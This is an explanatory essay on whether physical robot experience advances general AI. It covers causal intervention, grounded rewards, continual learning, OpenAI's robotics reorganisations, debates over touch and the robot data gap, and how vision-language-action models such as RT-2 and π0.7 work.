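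Even if the quantity did matter, cameras could supply it without robots. LeCun himself notes that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. V-JEPA 2, a video model that Meta released in 2025, was trained on a million hours, or as much as 62 four-year-olds have seen. Scientific American describes a much smaller model that learned to match words to images from 61 hours of footage recorded from one baby's viewpoint. Neither model had a body during this training. Since V-JEPA 2 was trained on far more footage than any child has seen and can do far less, it must lack something other than hours of footage. LeCun thinks the missing element is a better learning method, but it could also be the chance to act.

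### Intervention

A robot can change a scene and observe the result, which a camera can't do. Suppose a robot has to learn whether pushing a box near the top makes it tip over. Half the boxes in a warehouse are bottom-heavy and half are top-heavy, but they look identical. The workers who packed them know which is which. They find pushing high more comfortable, so they push most of the stable boxes high and the unstable ones low.

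| Type of box | Share that workers push high | Tips after a high push | Tips after a low push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-heavy | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Top-heavy | 10% | 80% | 30% |

A robot that only watches the workers will count how often each kind of push ends with a fallen box. Of the boxes it sees pushed high, 90% are bottom-heavy, and of those pushed low, 90% are top-heavy. It therefore finds

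P(tip | high) = 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.17

P(tip | low) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27

and concludes that high pushes are safer. Now the robot pushes the boxes itself and tosses a coin to choose the height. The coin has no connection with how anyone packed the box, so each kind of push meets both types equally often:

P(tip | do(high)) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.45

P(tip | do(low)) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15

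High pushes are in fact three times as dangerous. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do* notation for this distinction. P(Y | X) is the chance of Y among the cases where X happened, for whatever reason. P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y when somebody makes X happen regardless of the circumstances. With *z* standing for the type of box, the formulas differ only in their last term:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z | X)

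P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

More footage of the same workers wouldn't help. It would only make the robot more certain of the wrong answer.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) lists trouble in telling correlation from causation among the main weaknesses of learning by observation. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun gives an everyday example of how experimenting can help. Babies of about eight months throw toy after toy from a high chair and watch each one fall, which he interprets as an experiment on gravity. A helium balloon then fascinates them because it doesn't fall as the toys did.

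Observation alone can sometimes be enough, however. If the watching robot could tell which boxes were top-heavy, it could compare boxes with similar balance and get the right answer. LeCun points out that astronomers predict the paths of planets they cannot move. Babies also learn a lot before they can do much. According to Dupoux and colleagues, six-month-olds can tell both human and monkey faces apart, and by nine months they have specialised in human ones. Learning to walk is different, because children progress through rolling and crawling by trial and error and don't begin by copying adults.

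Language models can also learn about causes by reading about other people's experiments. Physics textbooks, for example, explain why pushing a box near the top tips it over. Acting in the world is most valuable for learning about causes and effects that nobody has written about, such as how a particular cloth folds or how hard one can squeeze a ripe tomato without damaging it.

A robot gets this benefit only if it varies its own actions, and robots that learn mainly from teleoperation do little of that. If a worker who knows the boxes drives the robot remotely, the recordings contain the worker's choices and the misleading pattern that comes with them. A simulated body can push boxes at random millions of times, and its conclusions will be as accurate as the simulator. Coding agents also intervene, though they learn about programs rather than boxes. Learning from intervention therefore requires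 the ability to act, but it requires a physical robot only for facts that simulators get wrong.

### Feedback that is hard to argue with

A language model can win approval for a bad answer by making it sound convincing, but a robot placing a plate on a table succeeds only if the plate stays there. Silver and Sutton make a broader version of this argument. They argue that when human experts reward an AI system by judging its proposals in advance, the system can't discover strategies that the experts undervalue. They prefer *grounded rewards*, which come from what actually happens. For example, an expert might reject a cake recipe on paper, but a person who eats the cake can report whether it tasted good. They add that an AI system trained to match expert opinion 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only contact with the world could have corrected it.

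Their main evidence comes from software. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving theorems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to test them. The checker's results are as objective as those of a physical experiment, and they arrive much faster. A robot that made one attempt a minute, day and night, would need 190 years to make a hundred million attempts. A thousand robots could do it in ten weeks, if they didn't break and somebody reset the scene each time.

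Silver and Sutton say that physical experience may act as a "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement, since a drug trial, for example, can't be rushed. Physical experience could still speed up general AI if some knowledge comes only from the physical world, because slow access to that knowledge is better than none. But wherever software can check the answer, AI can learn faster from software than from physical experience.

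Most tasks outside mathematics have no automatic checker. *Echo* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents in ordinary digital workplaces, where an agent can see what its action changed but has no automatic way to tell whether the user wanted that change. Robots have the same problem, because a robot can see right away that a plate fell, but somebody still has to define a reward for a tidy kitchen. One partial solution is to learn from the consequences of actions without scoring them. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains language agents on the states that follow their own actions, with no external reward, and a robot could learn from camera images in a similar way.

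Learning by trial and error needs only software, provided that the software includes a reliable way to check the results. A simulated body gives quick feedback about movement, but learning algorithms sometimes exploit errors in the simulator's physics. Training on a physical robot avoids this problem, so it is the best test of physical skills. Recorded video can't supply this kind of feedback because it doesn't show the learner's own mistakes.

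### Learning from one's own mistakes

People learn throughout their lives, but Dupoux and colleagues say that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" after deployment, and that experts have to collect new data and retrain them whenever conditions change. They doubt that larger training sets will solve this, because real life always contains rare cases and keeps changing. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) connects the problem to Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *Big World Hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, the world is so much larger than any agent that it will always seem to the agent to be changing, so no fixed policy can remain good enough indefinitely.

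Whether deployed models learn at all depends on what counts as learning. Silver and Sutton include adaptation *in context*, where a model uses feedback in its input without changing its weights. A coding agent that reads an error message and fixes its program is learning in that sense, but it usually loses what it learned when the session ends. The researchers agree that AI needs learning that lasts longer. Silver and Sutton want agents that operate in a single stream of experience for years. Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller that would decide when a system should observe, act or replay its memories, though they describe it as a blueprint that still needs a lot of work.

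The need for such learning is obvious in robots. Joints wear, objects move and every kitchen is different, so a robot with a fixed policy will meet situations its designers didn't plan for. If its weights never change, it won't learn from those situations and will keep repeating the same mistakes. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* finds that current robots offer no general guarantee of continual improvement across homes, workplaces and bodies. They mainly lack a learning method, and researchers can develop one on software agents, which also make mistakes and are far more numerous. Simulated bodies would also work, especially if the simulator changes over time. A robot would be a demanding test of the method, and it would have mistakes to learn from that no software agent makes.

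### What the view predicts

The view makes several predictions about how models with and without physical experience should differ.

If this view is right, training on physical interaction should improve a model on tasks that have nothing to do with the robot, most likely questions about causes, mechanics and planning. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in this part of their training and cost the same overall, since the money spent on robots could have bought more text, video or software practice. If the physically trained model improved only at handling objects, that would count against the view. A later section examines tests of this kind.

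The gain should also grow with the amount of physical experience. Supporters can explain any single failure by saying that the robot had too little data, but that explanation becomes hard to believe if robot companies multiply their data a hundredfold and the benefit outside robotics stays near zero.

The mechanisms imply different things about which experience helps. If LeCun's data argument is right, models should gain from large amounts of video, whether or not they ever act. If the benefit comes from intervention, a model that chooses its own actions should do better than one that watches recordings of the same length, especially on "what would happen if" questions. If real robots had an advantage over simulated ones, that would show that the physical world contributes something simulators leave out.

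Finally, if this view is right, models that learn only from text and software should progress more slowly in some area, and physical experience should help. In 2024 LeCun said that language models "can't really reason". By April 2026, he was crediting AI in his slides with writing code and winning the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asking instead why it couldn't clear a dinner table. Abstract reasoning therefore improved quickly without help from robots, and much of AlphaProof's success in mathematics came from experience that software can provide. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that experience is valuable, but not the idea that it has to be physical. Supporters of that idea need to find an ability outside robotics that stalls without physical training and improves with it.

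## The views that robotics follows AI progress or lags behind it

Robotics has a smaller role in the other two views. In one, it follows general AI progress, and in the other, it lags behind because robots lack data and a sense of touch. OpenAI has acted on both views at different times.

### OpenAI's changes of course

OpenAI was interested in robots from the start. A 2016 research plan included a robot that could do basic housework, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), a history of the company's robotics work. OpenAI's best-known robotics result was Dactyl, a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a block and, in 2019, to twist a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI varied the simulated friction and weights during training. The physical hand made mistakes, but it kept going when researchers put a glove on it, tied some of its fingers and nudged it with a toy giraffe.

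OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later said the company did so because robot data was scarce and other methods offered a more efficient path to general intelligence. Text was plentiful, so the company concentrated on language models, which led to ChatGPT in 2022.

OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024 and partnered with Figure until February 2025, when Figure ended the partnership to develop its own models. OpenAI then began producing the data it had lacked. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) describes a laboratory in San Francisco where about 100 people worked in three shifts, remotely driving robot arms to fold clothes or put bread in a toaster. Early tasks were as simple as dropping a rubber duck into a cup. According to The Decoder, the new team's goal was to build general-purpose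 robots that would push progress towards general intelligence, so OpenAI then hoped that robotics would help the rest of AI.

In November 2026, OpenAI disbanded its "OpenAI Robotics" team, 166 days after CEO Sam Altman had announced it with 19 job openings. The team's researchers joined the main research group, and its hardware and applied staff joined the company's larger Applied organisation.

OpenAI told Shao that it wanted to speed up its work on robots, not give up on them. At the start of 2026, its researchers had expected to build on video generators such as Sora, which need some implicit knowledge of how the physical world works. Then general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, interpreted the reorganisation as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem" but as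 a downstream application of general intelligence, like the coding and legal tools that companies build on the same models.

The reorganisation is evidence of what OpenAI's managers believe, but they also had finances to consider. The company reportedly lost $10.9 billion on operations in its latest quarter, was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and had already dropped Sora to free computing resources. It still planned to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

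OpenAI had no robotics team for about four years, concentrated on text and code, and ended up with a model, Astra, that can control a robot. This doesn't establish that work on text and code was enough, because the data laboratory opened well before Astra's release and outsiders don't know what Astra was trained on. 徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, reports two competing guesses about how Astra learned to handle three-dimensional space. One is that OpenAI paid people to make 3D models and label paths of movement, and the other is that the ability came from training on programming.

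### Robotics as an application

The argument that robotics follows AI progress is that very little of the knowledge behind many robot tasks is specific to robots. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University who founded a robot company, had Astra put a flower in a vase after his team had split the bottom of the stem. The forked stem would not fit through the neck, so Astra pinched the fork together and pushed it in. This mostly required general skills: understanding shapes, anticipating what will go wrong and changing the plan. A general model gets better at these through training that also serves programmers, designers and office workers, who help pay for it. A robotics company that trains its own model has to pay for the same knowledge out of robot sales.

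General models have also taken over more of the work of controlling robots. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to divide "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to move the arm. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, writes that generating the movements turned out to be the bigger bottleneck. Astra can specify the positions the gripper should move to. In Xu's cooking example, older models would plan to open the fridge and take out the eggs, whereas Astra can direct the hand to move two centimetres to the right, then a little closer if it misses. The lower-level control that remains is more like a set of reflexes.

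In one simulated test by Nvidia, an agent running Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised robot model. 钛媒体's *Agent、机器人与制药，谁先被GPT-6 Astra改写？* points out that OpenAI's release report for Astra did not mention robots. This fits the idea that robot skill was a by-product, although a company may leave things out of a release report for many reasons.

Robotics could also follow general AI by borrowing its methods instead of its models. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robot learning will repeat the history of language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. This is a much weaker claim than OpenAI's, because if robotics borrows only the methods, it still needs an enormous supply of data for robots to imitate.

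### Factory data and the last few millimetres

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, replies that companies working on factory floors collect physical data specific to each site, which general datasets can't reproduce (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). O’Shei adds that a factory can't depend on a model in a distant data centre, because the connection may be slow or fail. Walden Robotics, for example, relies on site-specific data. Its factory robots keep learning after deployment and ask for help when they need it (Stevens, 2026, *Data centers to factory floors*).

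Local data helps, but a robot may not need much of it. Nvidia's GR00T 2 was tested on 50 tasks that nobody had trained the target robot to do. It succeeded 40% of the time without practice and 95% of the time after five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes to record. Tedrake's point is also more about who has the data than about what kind of model should use it. A general model could learn from a factory's recordings too if the factory's owner shared them.

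Physical contact is a more serious problem for the first view. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, is enthusiastic about general models but says that tasks such as joining parts tend to fail in the last few millimetres. A robot can pick up a box slightly off-centre, but to push in a connector it has to get the angle, friction and force right, and a small error may break the part. Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots, found the same pattern on real hardware. Astra put blocks in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two.

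Xu's praise for Astra is limited to tasks in which nothing else is moving. He observes that it spends about as long reasoning about an easy movement as a hard one, which makes it very slow at simple tasks. Chen Boyuan, who founded another robotics company, said Astra might need 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup. He thinks AI for the physical world needs its own base model, because a 100-millisecond delay goes unnoticed in a chat window but can last three control cycles on a robot.

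Slowness looks like the easier problem, since developers can make models smaller or have them think less about easy steps. It is less obvious how a model could learn the feel of a connector from text, code and pictures.

### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks made touch the centre of his case against humanoid robot companies. He criticised the plan to record what people's hands do, train a network on the recordings and expect dexterity to result. Figure had just announced that it would teach its robots from first-person video, and Tesla was fitting workers with helmet and backpack cameras.

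Brooks accepts that this kind of learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, and that language models succeeded without the experience of the world that researchers had expected them to need. But he argues that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech recognition systems usually cut the sound into short overlapping pieces and separate the frequencies, using techniques that engineers developed to make speech understandable over the telephone. Image networks restore the grid of neighbouring pixels and scan it with layers that imitate part of an animal's visual cortex. Language models receive text in word fragments, and writing is an old technology for storing language. People have no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch. A video shows where the fingers went but not the pressure and slipping that guided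 them.

The hand senses much that a camera misses. Its hairless skin has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. In one, she takes seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a dropped match and takes about four times as long.

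The films show that touch makes a person much faster, but the woman in them still lit the match. She could also feel forces in the rest of her hand, so the films don't show how well she would have managed by sight alone. The historical argument also has a weakness, because since about 2020 many vision models have replaced the layers based on the visual cortex with a more general design and compensated with more training data. Careful preparation of the data may therefore be a way to get results early rather than a permanent requirement.

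A later experiment supports Brooks on the importance of touch but suggests that preparing the data may be easier than he expected. 徐 reports that a Tsinghua team converted a gripper's touch signals into images and gave them to Astra alongside the camera images, which raised Astra's average success rate from 76.3% to 93.8%.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. A policy reacts to current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. Robots with a slow planner above a fast policy partly answer this objection, but they don't address his complaint that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. The standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

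Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Six months earlier, according to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called general robotics "a few-years-away problem". Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia sells chips for training robots, and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

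### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in *Science Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). He calculated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest comparable set of robot recordings at the time held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

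The first number is about right. LeCun's estimate of 400,000 years at nine hours a day is equivalent to 150,000 years of non-stop reading. The forecast is much less secure because it makes four further assumptions:

- A general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot.
- An hour of robot recording is worth an hour of reading.
- Robots get no help from text, pictures, video or simulation.
- The rate of collection never rises.

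Vision-language-action models already contradict the third assumption, because they build on text and pictures. The fourth has also failed. One robot model from 2026 reportedly trained on roughly 436,500 hours of recordings. A year has 8,760 hours, so this amounts to

436,500 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 50 years

of continuous recording. If these hours are comparable with Goldberg's, the gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of 2,000. How long the rest would take depends almost entirely on how fast collection grows.

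| Growth in robot data, starting from 50 years' worth | Time to reach 100,000 years' worth |
|---|---|
| 50 years' worth added each year | about 2,000 years |
| Total doubles every year | about 11 years |
| Total doubles every six months | about 5½ years |

Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that language datasets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Developers built these datasets mostly by gathering existing text, and Epoch estimates the stock of good, accessible text at about 300 trillion tokens. Robotics has no such stock of existing data, so people have to record most of it.

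The full 100,000 years comes to about 877 million hours. If each person worked 2,000 hours a year, about 440,000 people could record it by teleoperation in one year, provided they had enough robots. Closing the gap would therefore be very expensive, but it need not take long. Whether anyone would pay for it depends on how useful a robot would be after the first few per cent of the data had been collected.

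Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually and disputes only how soon. To speed their arrival, he would combine learning with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of geometry and forces, to make robots reliable enough for paid work, where they could then collect data. Waymo's driverless taxis already do this, and so do the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which he cofounded. 雷峰网's *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？* reports that he was still arguing for the existence of the data gap in mid-2026. 陈 (2026) reports in *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？* that Yuke Zhu, who leads a robot-learning group at Nvidia, also discussed the shortage of data for humanoids in a June 2026 keynote.

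### An hour of text, video or teleoperation

Adding up hours is misleading when the recordings contain different things.

| One hour of | The scene | The movements | Force and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | described in words | described in words, if at all | described in words, if at all |
| Ordinary video | visible, usually from one angle | only estimates from flat images | missing |
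| Teleoperation | visible to the robot's cameras | exact position of every joint | usually crude or missing |
| A robot working alone | visible to the robot's cameras | exact position of every joint | whatever its sensors measure |

Text is convenient for training because each next word serves as the correct answer for the model to predict. Ordinary video doesn't contain the motor commands a robot needs to learn. Software can estimate the path of a hand from video, but Goldberg warns that an error of less than a millimetre may cause a robot to drop a glass of water.

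The amount of video is not the problem. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage. That is probably far too low, since at the rate LeCun quotes, people upload about 32,000 years of video every year.

Teleoperation records exactly what the robot did, but it requires a robot and a person for every hour of data. The person usually can't feel what the robot is touching, so the recordings are weakest on delicate tasks. Potter believes that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, estimates from videos that robots trained on them are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels but far too imprecise for plugging in connectors.

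One hour of robot data can be far more useful than another, even when both are perfect. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels, or about seven seconds per parcel. This is far more than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but it contains very little about laundry. A household robot would probably learn more from an hour in an unfamiliar kitchen than from another thousand hours of sorting parcels.

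The conversion between reading time and robot data is also arbitrary. A person reads about 15,000 words in an hour, while a robot given 50 commands a second receives 180,000. By that count, an hour of robot data contains 12 times as much as an hour of reading, but most commands are nearly identical to the ones before them. A total such as 50 years is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the data came from robots, how varied the tasks were and whether it included touch.

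### What would count against each view

If either view is right, robotics has so far gained more from general AI than it has contributed. The two views differ on what will happen next.

If robotics is an application of general intelligence, each new general model should control robots better than the last, even without additional robot data, and specialised models should lose their remaining advantages on real machines. TechRadar's *Robots could get a 'ChatGPT moment'* reports a testable forecast by Wang Xingxing, who expects the breakthrough in one to two years and thinks OpenAI's GPT-7 will power it. It would count against the view that robotics is an application of general intelligence if GPT-7 were much better than Astra at mathematics and programming but no better at plugging in a cable, while small models trained on robot data did the job reliably.

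OpenAI's reorganisation makes a general model's success at physical tasks harder to interpret. Its robotics researchers now work alongside the people who build its general models, so those models may start learning from robot recordings. If GPT-7 can plug in cables, that might be because of its general intelligence or because it trained on robot data. The second explanation would fit well with Brooks's and Goldberg's views. Outsiders could distinguish between the two explanations only if OpenAI disclosed what the model had trained on.

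Brooks's forecast would be wrong if a company profitably deployed humanoids with some dexterity before September 2035. One candidate is Apollo 2, a humanoid that used Google DeepMind's models to sort parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. But the trial covered one narrow task, and 凤凰网科技 notes that nobody has published the robot's long-term failure rate or production costs.

His claim about touch could be proved wrong sooner. Holson has proposed 15 challenges that any eight-year-old can manage, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. If a robot that had learned only from video could do most of them in unfamiliar homes, that would show that training doesn't require recordings of touch. A polished film of a single task would not be enough, since robot hands have often done well at one task and failed at the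 next.

If Goldberg is right, robots will become more general roughly as fast as their data grows in amount and variety. A robot that could work in most homes after training on a few hundred years of recordings would show that the 100,000-year target was far too high. Astra already moves blocks without demonstrations of the task, which suggests that simple handling needs much less robot data than his comparison implies. Astra has not yet provided similar evidence for tasks that depend on force.

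## How one model learned to see, follow instructions and move a robot

After training, a robot policy may have to deal with a new room, new objects, a differently worded request, a different robot body or a new task. It may generalise to one of these changes but fail at another. Much of the recent progress has come from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which handle perception, instructions and movement in one neural network.

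### From pixels to joints

A VLA starts with an *image encoder*, which cuts each camera image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers describing what it shows, such as the edge of a plate. An instruction such as "put the plate in the rack" becomes a similar series of lists, one for each word fragment. The model also receives the *robot state*, mainly the current angle of each joint, because the correct commands depend on the arm's starting position as well as the image.

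A language model then combines these inputs. Its attention layers link the numbers for "plate" to the numbers for the parts of the image where a plate appears. A final stage converts the result into commands for the joints or the gripper. The network learns to do this from demonstrations.

The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence has published the sizes of these parts for π0.7, its April 2026 model. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) started from Gemma 3, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), including 400 million in the image encoder. They added an *action expert*, an 860-million-parameter network that generates the movements. It has access to the larger network's internal results and is small enough to run quickly.

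### RT-2 and movements as text

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, made this kind of model popular by treating movements as text. Its robot data was about 130,000 demonstrations that 13 robots recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. Each action was a short list of numbers that set how far to move and rotate the gripper, how far to close it, and whether to stop. The engineers divided the range of each movement into 256 bins and gave each bin its own token. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one action, each bin would be about 0.8 millimetres wide. The model could then predict an action the same way it predicts the next word, and the engineers could train it on web pictures and robot recordings together.

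RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. Its predecessor RT-1, trained on the same demonstrations but not on web pictures and text, managed 32%. When someone asked for the extinct animal, RT-2 picked up a toy dinosaur, though no demonstration had taught it that. The web data helped the robot identify what to act on but taught it no new movements, so it still used the grasps and pushes from its demonstrations.

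RT-2 was also slow, with its largest version producing one to three actions a second. A robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per command. At 50 commands a second, a model that outputs one token per number would have to produce 700 tokens a second.

### Action chunks

An *action chunk* is a short sequence of actions that the model outputs all at once. Each chunk from π0.7 contains 50 actions, which is one second of movement on most of Physical Intelligence's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before it switches to a newer chunk.

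Longer chunks make movements smoother and give copying errors fewer chances to compound. They also make the robot slower to react. If a plate slips when the robot is halfway through a chunk, it will still finish the actions already scheduled. Computing the next chunk also takes time, during which the arm keeps moving. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 12 actions during training, or 240 milliseconds at 50 commands a second, so that new chunks would continue smoothly from movements already under way.

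### Flow matching

Simple copying can fail when more than one movement is correct. Suppose a cup stands in the way, and half the demonstrators passed it on the left (*a* = −1) and half on the right (*a* = 1). A network that outputs a single number and minimises the average squared error will output 0, which sends the arm straight into the cup. A model that outputs tokens avoids this because it can give each side a probability of one half and pick one. *Flow matching* also avoids it, without using bins, and generates the whole chunk together.

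In training, the engineers take a recorded action *a* and some random noise ε, choose a number τ between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

a^τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded action. The network *v* receives the mixture, the value of τ and the observation *o*, and it has to predict the direction from the noise to the action, which is *a* − ε. The loss to be minimised is

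L = E ‖v(a^τ, o, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

where E is the average over recorded actions, noise and values of τ. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, use this loss for LingBot-VLA, an open model from the Chinese company Robbyant. In practice *a* is a long list of numbers covering every joint in all 50 actions, but the arithmetic is the same for one number.

When the robot is working, there is no recorded action, so the model starts from noise and moves step by step in the direction the network predicts. Suppose the only correct action is *a* = 1 and the noise is ε = −0.5. A well-trained network predicts a velocity of 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. Each of ten steps of size 0.1 adds 0.15, so the value goes from −0.5 to −0.35, then to −0.2, and eventually to 1. Because the velocity never changes in this example, a single step of size 1 would give the same answer.

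The cup shows why several steps are necessary. If the noise comes from a standard bell curve, the best possible prediction at a value *x* is

v = [tanh(τx / (1 − τ)²) − x] / (1 − τ)

If the value starts again from −0.5, the first velocity is only 0.5 and points towards the middle, because pure noise contains no information about which side a demonstrator chose. One full step would end at 0 and hit the cup. With ten small steps, the value drifts to −0.35 after the fourth, then turns round and finishes at −1, safely on the left. Positive noise would have led to 1, so the random start determines the side, which the data leaves open. Five steps, the number π0.7 uses, are also enough in this example.

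Many recent models combine both methods. Ai and colleagues train the large network to predict compressed action tokens and the action expert to do flow matching. They stop the expert's corrections from reaching the large network. Token prediction gives the large network a more stable training signal and may help it keep its general knowledge, which robot training can damage. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also attaches a flow-matching expert to a token-based model, connecting the two at every layer.

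### Better eyes

Robot perception improved most when researchers started with image encoders already trained on web pictures instead of training from scratch. Such an encoder can recognise a colander even if no robot recording contains one. General image models are weaker on other information a robot needs, such as how far away the colander is, where there is free space to put it, and whether two cameras show the same one.

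Fang and colleagues trained an image-and-text model, Molmo2-ER, on 3.3 million extra examples of such questions. Its average score on 13 tests of spatial and physical reasoning rose by 17 percentage points to 63.8%, and it beat GPT-5 and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, both models from 2025, on nine of them. But the tests consist of questions about pictures and video, and a robot that judges a distance correctly can still fail to grasp the object.

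Wu and colleagues tested how depth information affects a robot's movement. A small cup nearby and a large one further away can look identical in a single picture, so they trained part of LingBot-VLA to reproduce the output of a separate model that estimates depth. They then compared versions with and without this training on 100 tabletop tasks.

| Robot | Success without depth | Success with depth |
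|---|---|---|
| AgileX | 15.50% | 18.93% |
| Galaxea R1Pro | 18.89% | 20.98% |
| Agibot G1 | 12.82% | 11.98% |
| Leju KUAVO 4 Pro | 17.59% | 15.60% |
| **Average** | **16.20%** | **16.87%** |

Depth helped two robots and hurt two others, and the average gain of 0.67 points is small enough to be chance, even with thousands of trials. In simulation the gain was between one and two points. Perhaps the model already got most of the depth information it could use from its three cameras, or perhaps poor depth perception did not cause most failures.

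Extra cameras help because a hand blocks the head camera's view as it closes on an object, while a camera on the wrist or in the palm still sees it. π0.7 accepts up to four camera views. It also takes up to six past frames from each, spaced one second apart, so that it can do tasks that depend on remembering what happened earlier. The movement policy on Figure's current humanoid, Figure 03, uses palm cameras and fingertip sensors as well as the head cameras. According to Fox, the fingertips detect forces as small as three grams, and each camera has a quarter of the delay of those on the previous robot.

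### Homes the robot had never seen

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (April 2025) focused on generalisation, which the company considered a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. The company tested wheeled robots with two arms in homes that were not in the training data, on jobs such as closing cabinets, wiping up a spill and putting dishes in the sink. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from robots of this kind doing housework, in roughly 100 homes. Most of the rest came from other robots and from the web. Performance in new homes improved as the number of training homes rose, and at around 100 it was close to that of a model trained in the test home.

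So a robot doesn't need new recordings for each home to do simple tidying. This weakens the argument that scarce data will keep robots from mattering, but only modestly, because a robot can make large errors and still get a plate into a sink.

The training data for π0.7 is broader and includes a lot of bad robot behaviour. A model trained simply to copy it would reproduce the bad behaviour along with the good. Ai and colleagues avoided this by labelling each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake. At test time, they ask the model for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. With these labels, failed attempts are useful for training because they cover awkward situations that never arise in good demonstrations.

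The researchers tested the labels on laundry folding by training eight models, half with labels and half without, on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the recordings. The models with labels kept improving as they were given more data, even though its average quality fell, while adding the worse recordings could harm the models without labels. Labelled failures from earlier tests also helped π0.7 match specialist models, including versions of π\*0.6 that had improved through practice, at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

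In another experiment, they removed a fifth of the robot data before training. Removing the fifth with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random fifth, which fits Goldberg's emphasis on variety.

### New instructions, bodies and tasks

A robot that always sees dishes go into the dish bin may learn to put them there even when told to do something else. To test for this, Ai and colleagues told π0.7 to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. Earlier models struggled with such reversals, and π0.7 did much better. For a second reversal, returning food from the microwave to the fridge, it needed an image generator to draw what its cameras should show a few seconds later. The model also followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it.

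Moving a skill to another body is harder. Physical Intelligence had recorded shirt folding mostly on small, light arms, and never on a pair of UR5e arms, which are industrial machines with much more reach and weight. π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e arms with an 80% success rate. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The people recording on the small arms usually tilted the gripper to pinch the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e arms π0.7 gripped from straight above, which suits larger arms.

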